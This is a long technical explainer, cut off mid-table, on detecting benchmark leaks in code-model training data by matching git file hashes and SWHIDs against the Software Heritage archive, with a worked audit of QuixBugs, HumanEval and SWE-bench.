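# Auditing language-model training data for benchmark leaks with file hashes from a universal code archive

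## Benchmark leaks and what a file hash can show

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes code. Researchers treat the score as an estimate of how the model will do on tasks it wasn't trained on. If the training data included some of the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, that estimate can be too high. Researchers call this overlap contamination, or a benchmark leak.

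One way to look for leaks is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and any change to a file changes its hash. An auditor can hash a benchmark's files and look up the hashes in an index of other files. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, keeps such an index. *Software Heritage Identifiers* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the archive holds about 30 billion source files, indexed by hash, and records every place where each file occurs.

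### Benchmarks and training corpora

A benchmark item consists of a task statement, a reference solution, and tests that decide whether an answer works. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 items. Each describes a short Python function for the model to write, and a program then runs the tests on the model's code. The usual score is pass@k, the percentage of items for which at least one of k attempts passes every test. SWE-bench takes its items from real software projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request from the code-hosting site GitHub and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a change that makes the tests pass. The reference solution, called the "gold patch", is the change the project's developers made, so it was already in the project's public history before it became part of the benchmark.

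A code model's training corpus comes largely from the same places. StarCoder, an open model from 2023, was trained on 305 million files in 86 programming languages. The files were part of The Stack, a dataset of more than 6 terabytes of permissively licensed code from public GitHub repositories. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it predicts each next piece of text better. A later stage, fine-tuning, repeats this on a smaller set of instructions and answers. Nothing enters the corpus after a date called the training cutoff.

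Benchmark items get into training data by several routes, and nobody reads all 305 million files to check for them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the benchmark's own repository, which a crawler may copy; blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups; fine-tuning sets that imitate benchmark questions; and developers who add test items on purpose to raise a score. Only copying the repository reliably brings in the original files.

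### Exact and semantic leakage

A formal definition comes from Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, a search for 83 software benchmarks in StarCoder's training data. Write E for the set of benchmark items and C for the set of samples in the training corpus. Leakage occurs if either of two conditions holds:

- Exact leakage: E ∩ C ≠ ∅. At least one benchmark item matches a training sample exactly.
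- Semantic leakage: there is an item e in E and a sample c in C for which f(e, c) = 1, where f is a function that returns 1 if the two are equivalent in meaning and 0 if they are not.

The first condition depends on what counts as an exact match. When Zhou and colleagues had people label candidate pairs, the label "exact copies" allowed differences in formatting and comments, which would change a file's hash. The second condition depends entirely on f, and no program can determine equivalence of meaning in general. Zhou and colleagues used human judgement for f. Two annotators looked at each pair, a third settled disagreements, and they accepted renamed variables and small additions or deletions as long as the logic stayed the same.

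*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider notion of equivalence, in which a training sample is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One example is item 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks. The item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution uses a stack and a loop. The duplicate in the training data uses recursion instead, with different names and a long explanatory comment, so the two have almost no lines in common.

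The number of leaks found depends heavily on how a leak is defined. Zhou and colleagues found four MBPP items in StarCoder's corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP item in the data of Olmo 3, another open model, although they searched only 1% of its pretraining text along with all of its fine-tuning data. The definition probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the corpora and search methods also differ. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the filters that developers normally use to remove benchmark items from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. Deleting the original questions therefore does little to fix a leak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likewise notes that paraphrases, solution fragments and records of discussions remain and can still lead a model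 to the answer.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that a leak inflated a model's score combines four claims:

1. The item was public before the training cutoff.
2. The item was in the training corpus.
3. The model memorised the item, meaning that it can reproduce the text.
4. The model's score is higher because of the item.

File hashes can support the claim that an item was public if the auditor matches them against an archive with dates. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) describes how to do this with World of Code, a research database of public version histories. The auditor computes the hash of a training or test sample and looks it up in the database, which returns the commits (recorded changes) that created or modified that version of the file, with their times and repositories. If the earliest commit predates the cutoff, the file was very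 likely available. A missing match is weaker evidence that the item was not public, because no archive is complete and the item may have been public in another form.

A hash match shows that a file is in a training corpus only if the match is against the corpus's own list of files. Some developers publish such a list, and The Stack and its successor, The Stack v2, both come with the hashes of their files. A match in a general archive is not enough. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted more than 26 billion file versions in World of Code, almost 45 times as many as in the full Stack v2, so most public files never reached that dataset. Even a file in a published dataset may have been removed before training, because developers often filter a dataset again before they use it.

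Memorisation is a property of the model, so no collection of files can establish it. A tester has to query the model, for instance by giving it the first half of a reference solution and comparing its continuation with the second half.

The effect on the score is even harder to determine, and the experiments do not all agree. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on corpora with different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. With a single copy, almost all the models predicted the test text better than they could have after any amount of training on the clean corpus, according to the researchers' extrapolation. More fresh data weakened the effect by diluting the copies.

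Training on a large amount of other text can greatly weaken the effect of leaked test items. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that repeated test items up to 144 times. When the training text exceeded five times the amount that the Chinchilla scaling rule prescribes for a model's size, even items repeated 144 times could lose their effect. Many current models are trained on more than that. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect can fade, but for items repeated 144 times it was still statistically significant after further training on five times the prescribed amount. An item that occurs once or twice in a very large corpus may therefore well have no measurable influence, but it is unclear whether this also holds for heavily copied items.

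Evidence from finished models is more ambiguous. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers searched for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both their test sets and the training data. They estimated that this overlap raised scores substantially on some benchmarks. On MATH and the reading test SQuAD, low thresholds for overlap marked much of the test set as contaminated, but the estimated gain was nil. The shared sequences can be stock phrases, so the overlap may overstate how many problems leaked.

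Zhou and colleagues compared leaked items with the rest of APPS, a benchmark of problems from programming websites. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked items at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the leaked items may also be easier. People post solutions to easy problems more often, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the contest site Codeforces were more likely to have duplicates in the Olmo 3 data. In their fine-tuning experiments, training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 on the unseen half. Items that never leaked can therefore gain from those that did, and when they do, comparing the two groups understates how much leakage raised scores.

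### How git computes a file's hash

Most public code lives in git, a version control system that stores files by content. Git's documentation calls the stored bytes of one file version a blob, and gives the rule for its hash:

1. Write the word `blob`, a space, the size of the content in bytes as a decimal number, and a null byte (a byte with the value zero).
2. Append the content of the file.
3. Apply SHA-1, a standard function that turns any sequence of bytes into 160 bits, usually written as 40 hexadecimal characters.

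The file's name and location do not affect its hash. In the tutorial chapter *Secrets Revealed*, the reader saves the word "sweet" and a line break under any name, and the chapter gives the hash in advance, `aa823728…`. The same hash appears in the blog post *Git Object ID Generation (3)* (2015), for a file named `rose`. A benchmark file that someone has renamed and moved to another repository is therefore as easy to find as the original.

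Software Heritage uses the same rule. SWHID's *Core identifiers* specifies that a file's identifier is the prefix `swh:1:cnt:` followed by this hash, so an auditor can compute the identifier without contacting the archive.

The method's weakness shows up in a file of two words. Many text editors add a line break at the end of a file, and others leave it out:

| Content | Bytes that go into SHA-1 | Hash |
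|---|---|---|
| `hello world` with a final newline | `blob 12`, null byte, 11 characters, newline | `3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad` |
| `hello world` without it | `blob 11`, null byte, 11 characters | `95d09f2b10159347eece71399a7e2e907ea3df4f` |

The value with the newline is the output of git's own command, as shown in the note *git hash-object is used to compute the SHA hash*. The value without it is from a test case in Docs.rs' *gitoid 0.9.0*, the source code of a library for computing git identifiers. Its developers took the value from a git repository. The two files look the same on a screen, but their hashes have no visible relation because changing one input byte scrambles SHA-1's whole output. One therefore cannot find similar files by searching for hashes "close" to a given one.

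Line endings can also change a file's hash, and they can differ on every line. Unix systems end a line with one byte (line feed, LF) and Windows traditionally uses two (carriage return and line feed, CRLF), which adds a hundred bytes to a hundred-line file. Git can convert between the two when it writes files to disk, and Addison (2024) points out in *git quirk* that files from one repository can then have different checksums on different operating systems. An auditor does better to use the hash that git has already stored than to hash the files in a working folder. The library on Docs.rs avoids the problem by converting CRLF to LF before it hashes, but if a file was stored with CRLF, the resulting identifier won't be in the archive.

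A file's hash also depends on its character encoding, since the letter é takes one byte in the older Latin-1 encoding and two in UTF-8. If someone copies a benchmark solution and adds a comment at the top, such as a licence notice or the line `# my solution`, the code runs exactly as before but the hash no longer matches.

False matches are not a practical worry. Attackers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but the odds that a benchmark file shares its hash with an unrelated file by chance are negligible, so a match means that the bytes are the same. If there is no match, the item may be missing or just altered.

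### Near-duplicates and Jaccard similarity

Two files that agree byte for byte are exact duplicates. Near-duplicates share most of their text but differ in at least one byte. To measure how much they share, researchers often break each text into small pieces and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of pieces. This is the number of pieces in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

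The function `def add(a, b): return a + b` splits into 12 names and symbols, which form 11 different pairs of neighbours: `def add`, `add (`, `( a` and so on. Two small edits have quite different effects.

- Adding the comment `# sum` at the end leaves all 11 pairs in place and creates two new ones. The similarity is 11/13, or about 0.85.
- Renaming `b` to `c` replaces three pairs. Eight remain in common out of 14 in total, and the similarity falls to 8/14, or about 0.57.

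Zhou and colleagues also used sequences of two tokens, and they sent pairs of samples with a similarity above 0.7 to their annotators. If the pieces are counted as they are here, the commented copy would exceed that threshold and the renamed one would not, although both still add two numbers. Renaming a single variable would lower the similarity less in a longer file. Computing the measure for every pair of files in a large corpus would take far too long, so researchers estimate it from short signatures with a method called MinHash.

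Jaccard similarity can detect matches that a file hash misses. The two versions of `hello world` have different hashes, but they contain the same words, so their similarity is 1. Jaccard similarity can still miss a copy when the texts differ greatly in length. If someone pastes the `add` function into a file that then has 1,000 different pairs, the similarity between function and file is 11/1,000, even though the file contains the whole function. The larger file's hash doesn't reveal the copy either, because the pasted function isn't hashed separately.

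The usefulness of a hash audit therefore depends on what share of benchmark items reach training corpora as whole, unaltered files. A lookup can find such files among billions, but it will miss pasted functions, edited copies and rewrites.

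## The Software Heritage archive and its record of where each file occurs

Software Heritage copies public source code from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and many smaller hosting sites, as well as from package registries and Linux distributions. *Software Heritage* (Di Cosmo, 2026) puts the number of these platforms at more than 5,000. How well an audit can establish that a benchmark file was public depends on how the archive dates files and how much public code it has collected.

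### One graph for all the code

Software Heritage's *Data model* distinguishes five kinds of stored object:

- A content is what git calls a blob.
- A directory is a list of names, each with access permissions and the identifier of a file or another directory.
- A revision, or commit, is the state of a whole project at one moment. It points to the project's top directory and to the preceding commits, and carries an author, a date and a message.
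- A release is a commit that the developers have marked as important, for instance as version 1.0.
- A snapshot is a list of all the branches and releases of a repository at the time the archive looked at it.

The archive also records each visit its crawler makes to an origin, which is an address from which it collects code, such as a repository's URL. The record of a visit consists of the origin, the time and the snapshot the crawler found there.

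The stored objects form a Merkle graph, named after Ralph Merkle, who described the construction in 1987. Each object's identifier is a hash of its own data and the identifiers of the objects it points to. If someone changes one byte of a file, the file gets a new identifier, and so do the directory that lists it, every directory above that one, and the commit. If two directories have the same identifier, everything below them is the same. An auditor can therefore test a whole benchmark folder with a single hash, but the match fails if even one file has been added or altered.

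The archive stores each object only once, however many projects contain it. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Software Heritage*, illustrates this with a small project called helloworld, which the crawler visited three times on 9 February 2018. On the first visit, at 12:38, it stored the project's files, directories, commits, one release and a snapshot. Nothing had changed by the second visit, at 13:29, so the archive recorded only the time and a link to the existing snapshot. On the third visit, at 15:52, the crawler found a new commit that moved the source code into a folder named `src`. The archive added the commit, its new top directory and a new snapshot. It didn't store the program file again, because moving a file doesn't change its hash.

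According to Nesbitt, by the beginning of October 2026 the archive held 30 billion files, 23 billion directories and 6 billion commits from 445 million origins. Di Cosmo reports about 1 trillion links between objects and about 3 petabytes of storage.

### SWHIDs and the weakness of SHA-1

Every object in the archive has a SWHID, short for Software Hash Identifier. The text of the GPL3, a common open-source licence, has the identifier `swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2`. Its four parts are the name of the scheme, the scheme's version, a code for the object's type, and a hash. The code is `cnt` for a file, `dir` for a directory, `rev` for a commit, `rel` for a release and `snp` for a snapshot.

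A file's hash is git's blob hash. Under the SWHID specification, a directory's hash is the SHA-1 of a sorted list containing the permissions, name and hash of each entry. The list has the same kind of prefix as a file, but with the word `tree` instead of `blob`. Because the list contains file names, renaming a file changes its directory's hash. The input for a commit's hash includes the hashes of its top directory and parent commits, the names of the author and committer, two timestamps and the message.

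All of this follows git, so any git repository on a disk already contains valid SWHIDs, even if the archive does not hold the code. SWHID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists snapshots as the only exception, because git has no way to refer to them. Optional additions after the hash can specify an origin, a path or a range of lines, so an auditor can cite one function in one repository and others can check the same text. ISO published the scheme as an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025). Di Cosmo's *Announcement* (2025) gives the publication date as 23 April.

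The standard inherits SHA-1's weakness to constructed collisions, which researchers demonstrated in 2017 with the SHAttered attack. SWHID's *Terms and definitions* therefore prescribes a version of SHA-1 that returns no hash when it detects traces of such an attack, so a manipulated file may have no valid SWHID. Git's prefix also helps, because putting the word `blob` and the file's length before the content usually breaks a collision prepared for two bare files.

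Software Heritage's *Relational schema* lists three other hashes for every file: SHA-1 without git's prefix, SHA-256 and BLAKE2s-256. An auditor who doubts a match can compare the SHA-256 values, for which nobody has demonstrated a collision. The additional hashes also help if a dataset identifies its files by ordinary SHA-1 or SHA-256. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, wrote in January that work on a second version of the identifier, probably with SHA-256, had begun but had no timetable. Benchmark audits don't need it yet, since SHAttered constructs both colliding files together and can't produce a file that collides with one somebody else has already published.

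### How fast public code grows and how often files recur

The links in the graph lead from commits to files. An auditor needs to follow them in reverse, from a file to every commit that contains it, and there can be a great many such commits. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) measured the scale of this problem in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, using a copy of the archive from 13 February 2018 with about 4 billion distinct files, 943 million commits and 46 million origins.

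Researchers went through all the commits in timestamp order and noted when each file and each commit first appeared anywhere in the archive. From 1999, when the hosting site SourceForge opened, growth was very regular. In year t, the number of new files was about 2.5·e^(0.37(t−1970)) and the number of new commits about 60·e^(0.27(t−1970)). A quantity that grows at rate r doubles every ln 2 / r years, so the number of new files doubled about every 22 months and the number of new commits about every 30 months. Because files grew faster, the average number of new files per commit also doubled about every seven years.

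A newer fit by Di Cosmo gives slightly longer doubling times, 2.05 years for files and 2.87 for commits. The archive itself has grown more slowly, from 4 billion files in early 2018 to 30 billion in autumn 2026, doubling about every three years. Either the growth of public code has slowed or the crawler has fallen behind it. If the crawler has fallen behind, a search for recent files may miss some of them.

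To estimate how often the same file recurs, Rousseau and colleagues took all the files whose SHA-1 hash begins with `aaa`, about 1 million of them, and counted the commits that contain each one. These files work as a random sample because SHA-1 spreads its values evenly. Over 100,000 of them occurred in more than 100 commits, tens of thousands in more than 1,000, and thousands in more than 100,000.

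The number of commits in which a file occurs follows a power law with an exponent of about −1.5, up to a cut-off at the highest counts. Files that occur in exactly n commits become about 32 times rarer with each tenfold increase in n, because 10^1.5 is about 32. The number of files that occur in *at least* n commits falls much more slowly, by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase, so files that occur in very many commits are not rare.

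Each commit represents the whole project, so a licence text that nobody touches during 5,000 commits occurs in all 5,000. A file can therefore occur in many commits even if few people have copied it. The number of repositories containing a benchmark solution is a better measure of how widely it has spread than the number of commits.

Rousseau and colleagues compared two more samples of about 1 million files each and found that files of up to 100 bytes had far more occurrences than files between 100,000 and 1 million bytes. Few useful things fit in 100 bytes, and different developers often write the same empty file or single import line independently. A match for such a file is therefore poor evidence that anyone copied a benchmark. Companies that sell tools for tracing code often leave small files out of their indexes. The journal version of the study, *Software Provenance Tracking at the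 Scale of Public Source Code* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2020), notes that leaving them out reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so generic small files can't be the only cause.

Rousseau and colleagues separately measured how many files each line of code occurs in. They split 2.5 million C files from commits dated between 1980 and 2001 into lines and removed spaces, tabs and final semicolons, which left about 64 million different lines. The number of files per line also follows a power law, with a steeper exponent of about −2.2, so lines found in ten times as many files are about 160 times rarer. An index of lines would therefore contain less repetition than an index of files and commits, and it could find a pasted function that a file hash misses. The researchers left building such an index to future work.

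Commits also recur, because a fork of a repository starts with the original's whole history. The 2019 study found an exponent of −1.9 for the number of repositories that share a commit, and concluded that commits recur much less than files do. The journal version used a new sample of about 6% of all commits and found an exponent of −1.5, the same as for files in commits. It kept the earlier conclusion, but the exponents alone no longer support it.

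### Three ways to index files by commit

The simplest index has one entry for every occurrence of every file in every commit. Rousseau and colleagues calculated that such an index would have needed 8.5 trillion entries for the whole archive as of 2018. They compared this flat model with two others that use the directories to save space.

Suppose a project consists of the file `main.py` and a folder `lib` with 100 different files. The first commit creates all 101 files, and each of the next 999 commits changes only `main.py`.

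The flat model stores one entry for each of the 101 files in every commit, which makes 101,000 entries for 1,000 commits. A lookup is immediate because the index already lists every commit that contains the file.

The recursive model reverses the archive's links. It stores entries from each file to the directories that list it, from each directory to the directories above it, and from each top directory to its commits. The folder `lib` never changes, so its files need only 100 entries. Each commit has a new top directory, which needs one entry for its version of `main.py`, one for `lib` and one for the commit, bringing the total to 3,100. Lookups are slow because the search has to go through every directory above the file before it reaches a commit.

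The compact model separates the new parts of a commit from the old ones. Its central idea is the isochrone subgraph ("isochrone" means "of the same time"), which is the part of a commit's directory tree that appears for the first time in that commit. To find it, the program starts at the top directory and keeps only the directories whose earliest known timestamp equals the commit's own. The program processes commits one at a time, ideally in order of date:

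1. It finds the isochrone subgraph of the commit.
2. It enters every file listed directly in one of these new directories as occurring in the commit.
3. Where a new directory lists an old one, it enters the old directory as occurring in the commit.
4. If it hasn't met the old directory at such a boundary before, it also lists all the files below it, at any depth. Otherwise it does not open the directory again.

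In the example, the first commit gets 101 direct entries because all its files are new. Each of the 999 later commits needs two entries, one for the new `main.py` and one for the old folder `lib`, which adds 1,998. The program lists the 100 files in `lib` only once, which adds another 100. The total is 2,199 entries, about a forty-sixth of the flat index. A lookup for a file in `lib` finds the first commit in the direct entries and the other 999 through the folder.

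A file's first occurrence is always among the direct entries. A directory's hash depends on the hashes of its files, so a directory that contains a new file must also be new and belongs to the isochrone subgraph. This makes it quick to find the earliest commit that contains the file.

Rousseau and colleagues then counted the entries that each model would need for 38.2 million real commits:

| Model | Entries | How a lookup finds all commits |
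|---|---|---|
| Flat | 654 billion | Reads them directly |
| Compact | 19.3 billion | Reads direct entries, then goes through old directories |
| Recursive | 2.6 billion | Climbs through every directory above the file |

The compact index was 34 times smaller than the flat one but 7.4 times larger than the recursive one, although in the example it is smaller than the recursive one. Real projects have nested folders that change often, and the compact index may have to list the same files again for each version of a large folder. Most of its entries came from these lists.

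The 34-fold saving was measured only on commits dated up to 1 January 2005, which predate git and make up about 4% of the commits in the 2018 archive. The ratio had stabilised by the end of the test, but developers have since adopted forks and pull requests, which multiply copies in new ways. From a working version of the compact index, the researchers extrapolated a size of 13 terabytes for the whole 2018 archive, which would fit on about $4,000 worth of disks. They reasoned about which model would give faster lookups but did not time any.

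### The queries and the service that runs today

The index has to support two queries. "First occurrence" returns the commit with the earliest timestamp that contains a file, and an auditor can compare this date with a model's training cutoff. "All occurrences" returns every commit that contains the file. From these commits, the auditor can find the repositories that contained copies and check whether a training corpus included any of them. The auditor can also check the earliest date by seeing whether other copies have similar dates.

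The service that Software Heritage later built uses a model similar to the compact one. According to Software Heritage's *swh-provenance design*, a program first computes the earliest commit date for every file, then selects a set of "frontier directories" to limit the number of combinations. One table lists the files in each frontier directory, and another lists the commits that contain the directory. A third lists the files that a commit contains outside any frontier directory. Building the whole database takes about a day, and looking up specific rows takes 100 to 200 milliseconds.

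By default the service returns a single "best" answer, which Software Heritage's *Provenance* currently defines as an origin that contains the oldest commit with the file. According to the reference page for the web interface, also titled *Provenance*, only users with special permission can run these queries, and the quality of the results is not guaranteed. An auditor without this permission can still do most of the audit in two steps. The first is a separate lookup, which Nesbitt uses in a browser tool, that accepts a batch of SWHIDs and returns which of them are in the archive. The second is to find the commits and repositories in a downloadable index, Software Heritage's *Provenance Index (all releases and revisions)* (2024). The index is based on the archive as of 6 December 2024, so it omits anything collected after that date.

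### Commit dates and visit dates

A commit's timestamp normally comes from the developer's computer clock, but the developer can set the timestamp to any value. Some timestamps are obviously wrong. In the 2018 archive, Rousseau and colleagues found that 0.75% of the data was dated 1 January 1970, the zero point of Unix time, probably because of faulty conversions from older version control systems. Another 0.1% had dates later than the copy of the archive. A false but plausible date would not stand out in this way.

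Like earlier studies, the researchers treated forged dates as a marginal problem. Which commit counts as the first doesn't matter for measuring the size of an index, but it does matter for an audit. The first-occurrence query picks the earliest date among what may be thousands of commits, so a single false early date is enough to produce a wrong answer. In their notes in Software Heritage's *swh.provenance.interface* module, the developers also concede that they can't fully trust commit dates to identify a file's first appearance.

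Even a correct commit date can be earlier than the date of publication, because developers can keep commits on their own computers before uploading them. In the helloworld project, the commit that moved the code to `src` is dated 8 February 2018, 15:26. The crawler visited at 13:29 the next day without finding it and first found it at 15:52, so the commit was at least 22 hours old when it became visible in the repository. For other projects the delay can be months or years, for instance when a company releases a private repository with its full history.

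Visit dates don't have this problem, because the archive records them using its own clock. If the snapshot from a visit leads to a file, the file was public at that time. The file was therefore published no later than the earliest such visit and, if the commit date is correct, that copy was published no earlier than the commit date.

Suppose a model has a training cutoff of 1 September 2023, and a benchmark solution appears in a commit dated March 2023. If the crawler first found the commit in June, the solution was public before the cutoff, even if somebody forged the March date. If the crawler first found it in November, the solution may have become public before or after the cutoff. The auditor then has to rely on the commit date or look for copies that the crawler found earlier. Similar commit dates on copies by unrelated developers make forgery less likely, but they don't show when anyone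 uploaded the file.

Finding visit dates takes an extra step, because the provenance index links files to commits and commits to origins, but not to visits. Visit times are in the archive's graph dataset, which Software Heritage publishes separately. An auditor has to go through an origin's visits in chronological order and find the first snapshot that leads to the commit. The archive launched in 2016, so visits can't show when older code was first published, but this matters little for benchmarks and models from the 2020s. Anyone can ask the archive to save a public repository, so developers of a new benchmark can request a visit on the day of release, which would leave a lasting record that the files were public by then.

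### What a failed lookup means

Nesbitt tested the archive's coverage on 23 and 24 September 2026 using about 9,800 widely used software packages and the roughly 7,000 repositories they come from. The archive had the current commit of the main branch for 71.3% of the repositories. It also had 89.9% of the commits behind the releases that Nesbitt could match to packages.

Most of the gaps were in recent changes. Among the repositories whose current commit was missing, 95.1% had an older snapshot in the archive, once Nesbitt also searched under their past addresses. Together, the two percentages mean that only about 1.4% of all the repositories had neither the current commit nor an older snapshot. The 46 hardest cases had no snapshot at any known address and no matching release. Nesbitt downloaded these projects in full, looked up their contents by hash, and found that the archive had some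 of the content of every one, presumably from copies elsewhere, even though searching by repository address had failed.

These figures probably overstate how well the archive covers the places where benchmark solutions tend to end up. Nesbitt tested important packages, and the crawler is less likely to regularly visit a student's repository with a few copied exercises. It can't return to all 445 million origins equally often. If a repository appeared and vanished between two visits, or was on a site that the archive doesn't crawl, its files may be absent altogether.

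A failed lookup therefore means that the archive has no file with exactly these bytes. If the file is only a few weeks old, the crawler may not have reached it yet. If it has been in a well-known repository for years, a difference in the bytes is more likely, such as a converted line ending or an added comment. Rousseau and colleagues mention that such trivial differences could be removed before hashing, but this would require a new index of all the files, with even more repetition to store.

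An auditor can narrow down the reasons for a failed lookup by first looking up the benchmark's official files as a control. If the archive has visited the official repository since the developers added those files, this lookup should succeed, and a failure suggests the auditor hashed different bytes. If the archive has the official files but the lookup for an edited version fails, the method works and the archive has no exact copy of that version.

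## A worked audit of QuixBugs, HumanEval and SWE-bench by file hash

A file-hash audit reveals much more about some benchmarks than others because it looks up files, and benchmarks package their tasks in different ways. QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one bug each, keeps each program in its own file. HumanEval puts all 164 problems into one compressed file. In SWE-bench, most parts of an item aren't files.

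The examples here show what the audit should find, based on how git, the archive and the benchmarks store their data. They are not results from an actual run.

### The procedure

1. Turn every item into one or more files, and note whether each file contains the question, the answer or the tests. This proves nothing yet, but it determines what a later match will mean.
2. Compute git's hash for each file, or read it from the benchmark's own repository, and put `swh:1:cnt:` in front to get the SWHID.
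3. Ask the archive which of these SWHIDs it holds. A positive answer proves that exactly these bytes were public somewhere before the query, but gives neither a place nor a date.
4. For the files that the archive holds, find the commits and repositories that contain them and the date of the earliest visit that leads to each file. This proves that the file was public by then.
5. Compare that date with the model's training cutoff. If it is earlier, the model's developers could have collected the file.
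6. Look for the same hashes in the training corpus's own list of files. A match proves that the corpus contained the file when its developers made the list.

In step 3, a program sends the identifiers to a web address called the `known` endpoint. According to Software Heritage's *SWHIDs (SoftWare Hash IDentifiers)*, one request can contain up to 1,000 identifiers, and the response is true or false for each. Sample (2021), in *Preservation of Guix Report*, calculated that a user without an account could check 120,000 identifiers an hour, which is plenty for a benchmark. The auditor doesn't have to write the program, because Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.scanner.client* (2021) contains one.

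Software Heritage has a second endpoint, `known`, which takes the SHA-1 hash of the bare file without git's prefix. Sample linked to the wrong endpoint at first and had to send a correction. If an auditor sends git hashes to `known`, every file will appear to be missing. The control lookup of the official files would expose the mistake.

*The Stack v2*, a dataset built by the research project BigCode, is a convenient example for step 6 because it contains file identifiers rather than the files themselves. It also gives each file's path, its repository's name, and the dates of the commit and of the archive's visit, so a match answers much of step 4 as well. The auditor should compare hashes with the column `content_id`, which contains the archive's identifier for the content. The neighbouring column, `blob_id`, is used to find the file in cloud storage. The list covers 3.28 billion files,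 but the auditor only has to keep the benchmark's hashes in memory and read through the list once.

An audit needs the version of the list that matches the model's training data. BigCode trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1. For version 2.1.0, it removed the repositories of owners who had opted out before 9 April 2024 and others that had become private or unreachable. An auditor who searches the newer list could therefore miss a file that was in StarCoder2's training data. BigCode also publishes the dataset in four stages, from the full collection to two filtered training sets, and the filtered sets are better to search.

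### QuixBugs: one program per file

From 2011 to 2013, the search company Quixey ran a contest in which programmers had one minute to fix a classic algorithm with a bug on a single line. The *QuixBugs* repository contains 40 of these programs in both Python and Java. The buggy versions are in the folders `python_programs` and `java_programs`, and the corrected Python versions are in `correct_python_programs`.

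Step 1 is easy for QuixBugs because each defective program is a question and its corrected version is the answer. The Python programs yield 80 hashes and the defective Java programs another 40, so a single request to the archive can cover all 120.

If someone uploads an unedited clone of the repository under another name, all 120 hashes match. The auditor can also start with the directory hash of `correct_python_programs`, which covers all 40 answers, and check the separate file hashes if that lookup fails.

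Zhou and colleagues found such a clone, `PatrickShaw/QuixBugs`, in StarCoder's training data. They searched by similarity, so their result doesn't show how many of the clone's files a hash search would have found.

The meaning of a match depends on which file matched. If the corpus contains only the defective version of a program, the question has leaked but not the answer. If it contains only the corrected version, the model has been trained on a working program but not on the bug it will have to repair. A full clone of the repository contains both. BigCode groups files by repository in its training sets, so the two versions may well appear close together in training, which probably helps a model most on a repair task.

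Hash matching can miss Java copies more easily than Python copies. Each Java program declares its package, `java_programs`, near the top of the file. Anyone who moves the programs to another package has to edit that line in each file, which changes all 40 hashes. The repository also contains compiled versions of the Java programs. An auditor can look these up in the archive, but not in The Stack v2, because BigCode left out binary files.

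A single match for a very short program could be a coincidence, as with any small file. Forty matches in one repository are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the auditor should count the matching items in each repository before treating any of them as a leak. The auditor should also hash earlier versions of each program from the benchmark's history, because a clone keeps the files as they were when it was made.

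### HumanEval: 164 problems in one compressed file

HumanEval's repository, OpenAI's *human-eval*, is mostly code for running a model's answers against the tests. Ciro Santilli notes on his website that the problems are in a single file, `data/HumanEval.jsonl.gz`. This is a text file with one record per line (`.jsonl`), compressed with gzip (`.gz`).

An auditor can use this file's hash to find copies of the whole package, but not to check for a single problem, because any matching file contains all 164. Unpacking the file and compressing it again will often change the hash even though the problems are the same, because gzip can store the original file's name and modification time along with the content.

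OpenAI (2022) also distributes the same problems on the dataset site Hugging Face, as one file in Parquet, a binary format for tables. An auditor should therefore hash at least three files: the compressed original, the unpacked text and the Parquet file. None of these hashes can be computed from another, so the auditor needs a copy of each file.

The compressed HumanEval file can't match anything in a corpus like The Stack v2, because BigCode left out binary files. An unedited clone of OpenAI's repository would contribute only its text files, which include the code for running the tests but not the problems. Matches on those files therefore don't show that the problems leaked. The missing `.gz` file doesn't prove that HumanEval is absent either, because someone may have uploaded the unpacked text, which the rule about binary files doesn't exclude.

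An auditor can also guess what a file with a single problem would look like. Each record includes a prompt with the beginning of the function, a reference solution and a test. The auditor could build three files per problem: the prompt alone, the prompt with the solution, and both with the test. Each file can end with or without a line break and use Unix or Windows line endings, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. For 164 problems, that makes 1,968 hashes, which the auditor can check in two requests to the archive.

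These guesses could find a repository that stores each problem as a separate Python file. A match for a complete prompt and solution would be good evidence of copying because, according to OpenAI's dataset card, people wrote the problems by hand to keep them out of the training data of code models. The lack of a match would be only weak evidence against copying, since one extra import line or blank line is enough to make all 12 guesses fail.

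Dates are not much help with HumanEval either. Current models all have cutoffs later than its release, so step 5 confirms that the problems were available, but only step 6 can show whether they were in the corpus.

### SWE-bench: an item that is mostly not a file

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 items. They come as records in a dataset, and the guide on SWE-bench's website lists what each record contains. Only some of it corresponds to anything in a project's repository:

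| Part of the item | What it is | What an auditor can hash |
|---|---|---|
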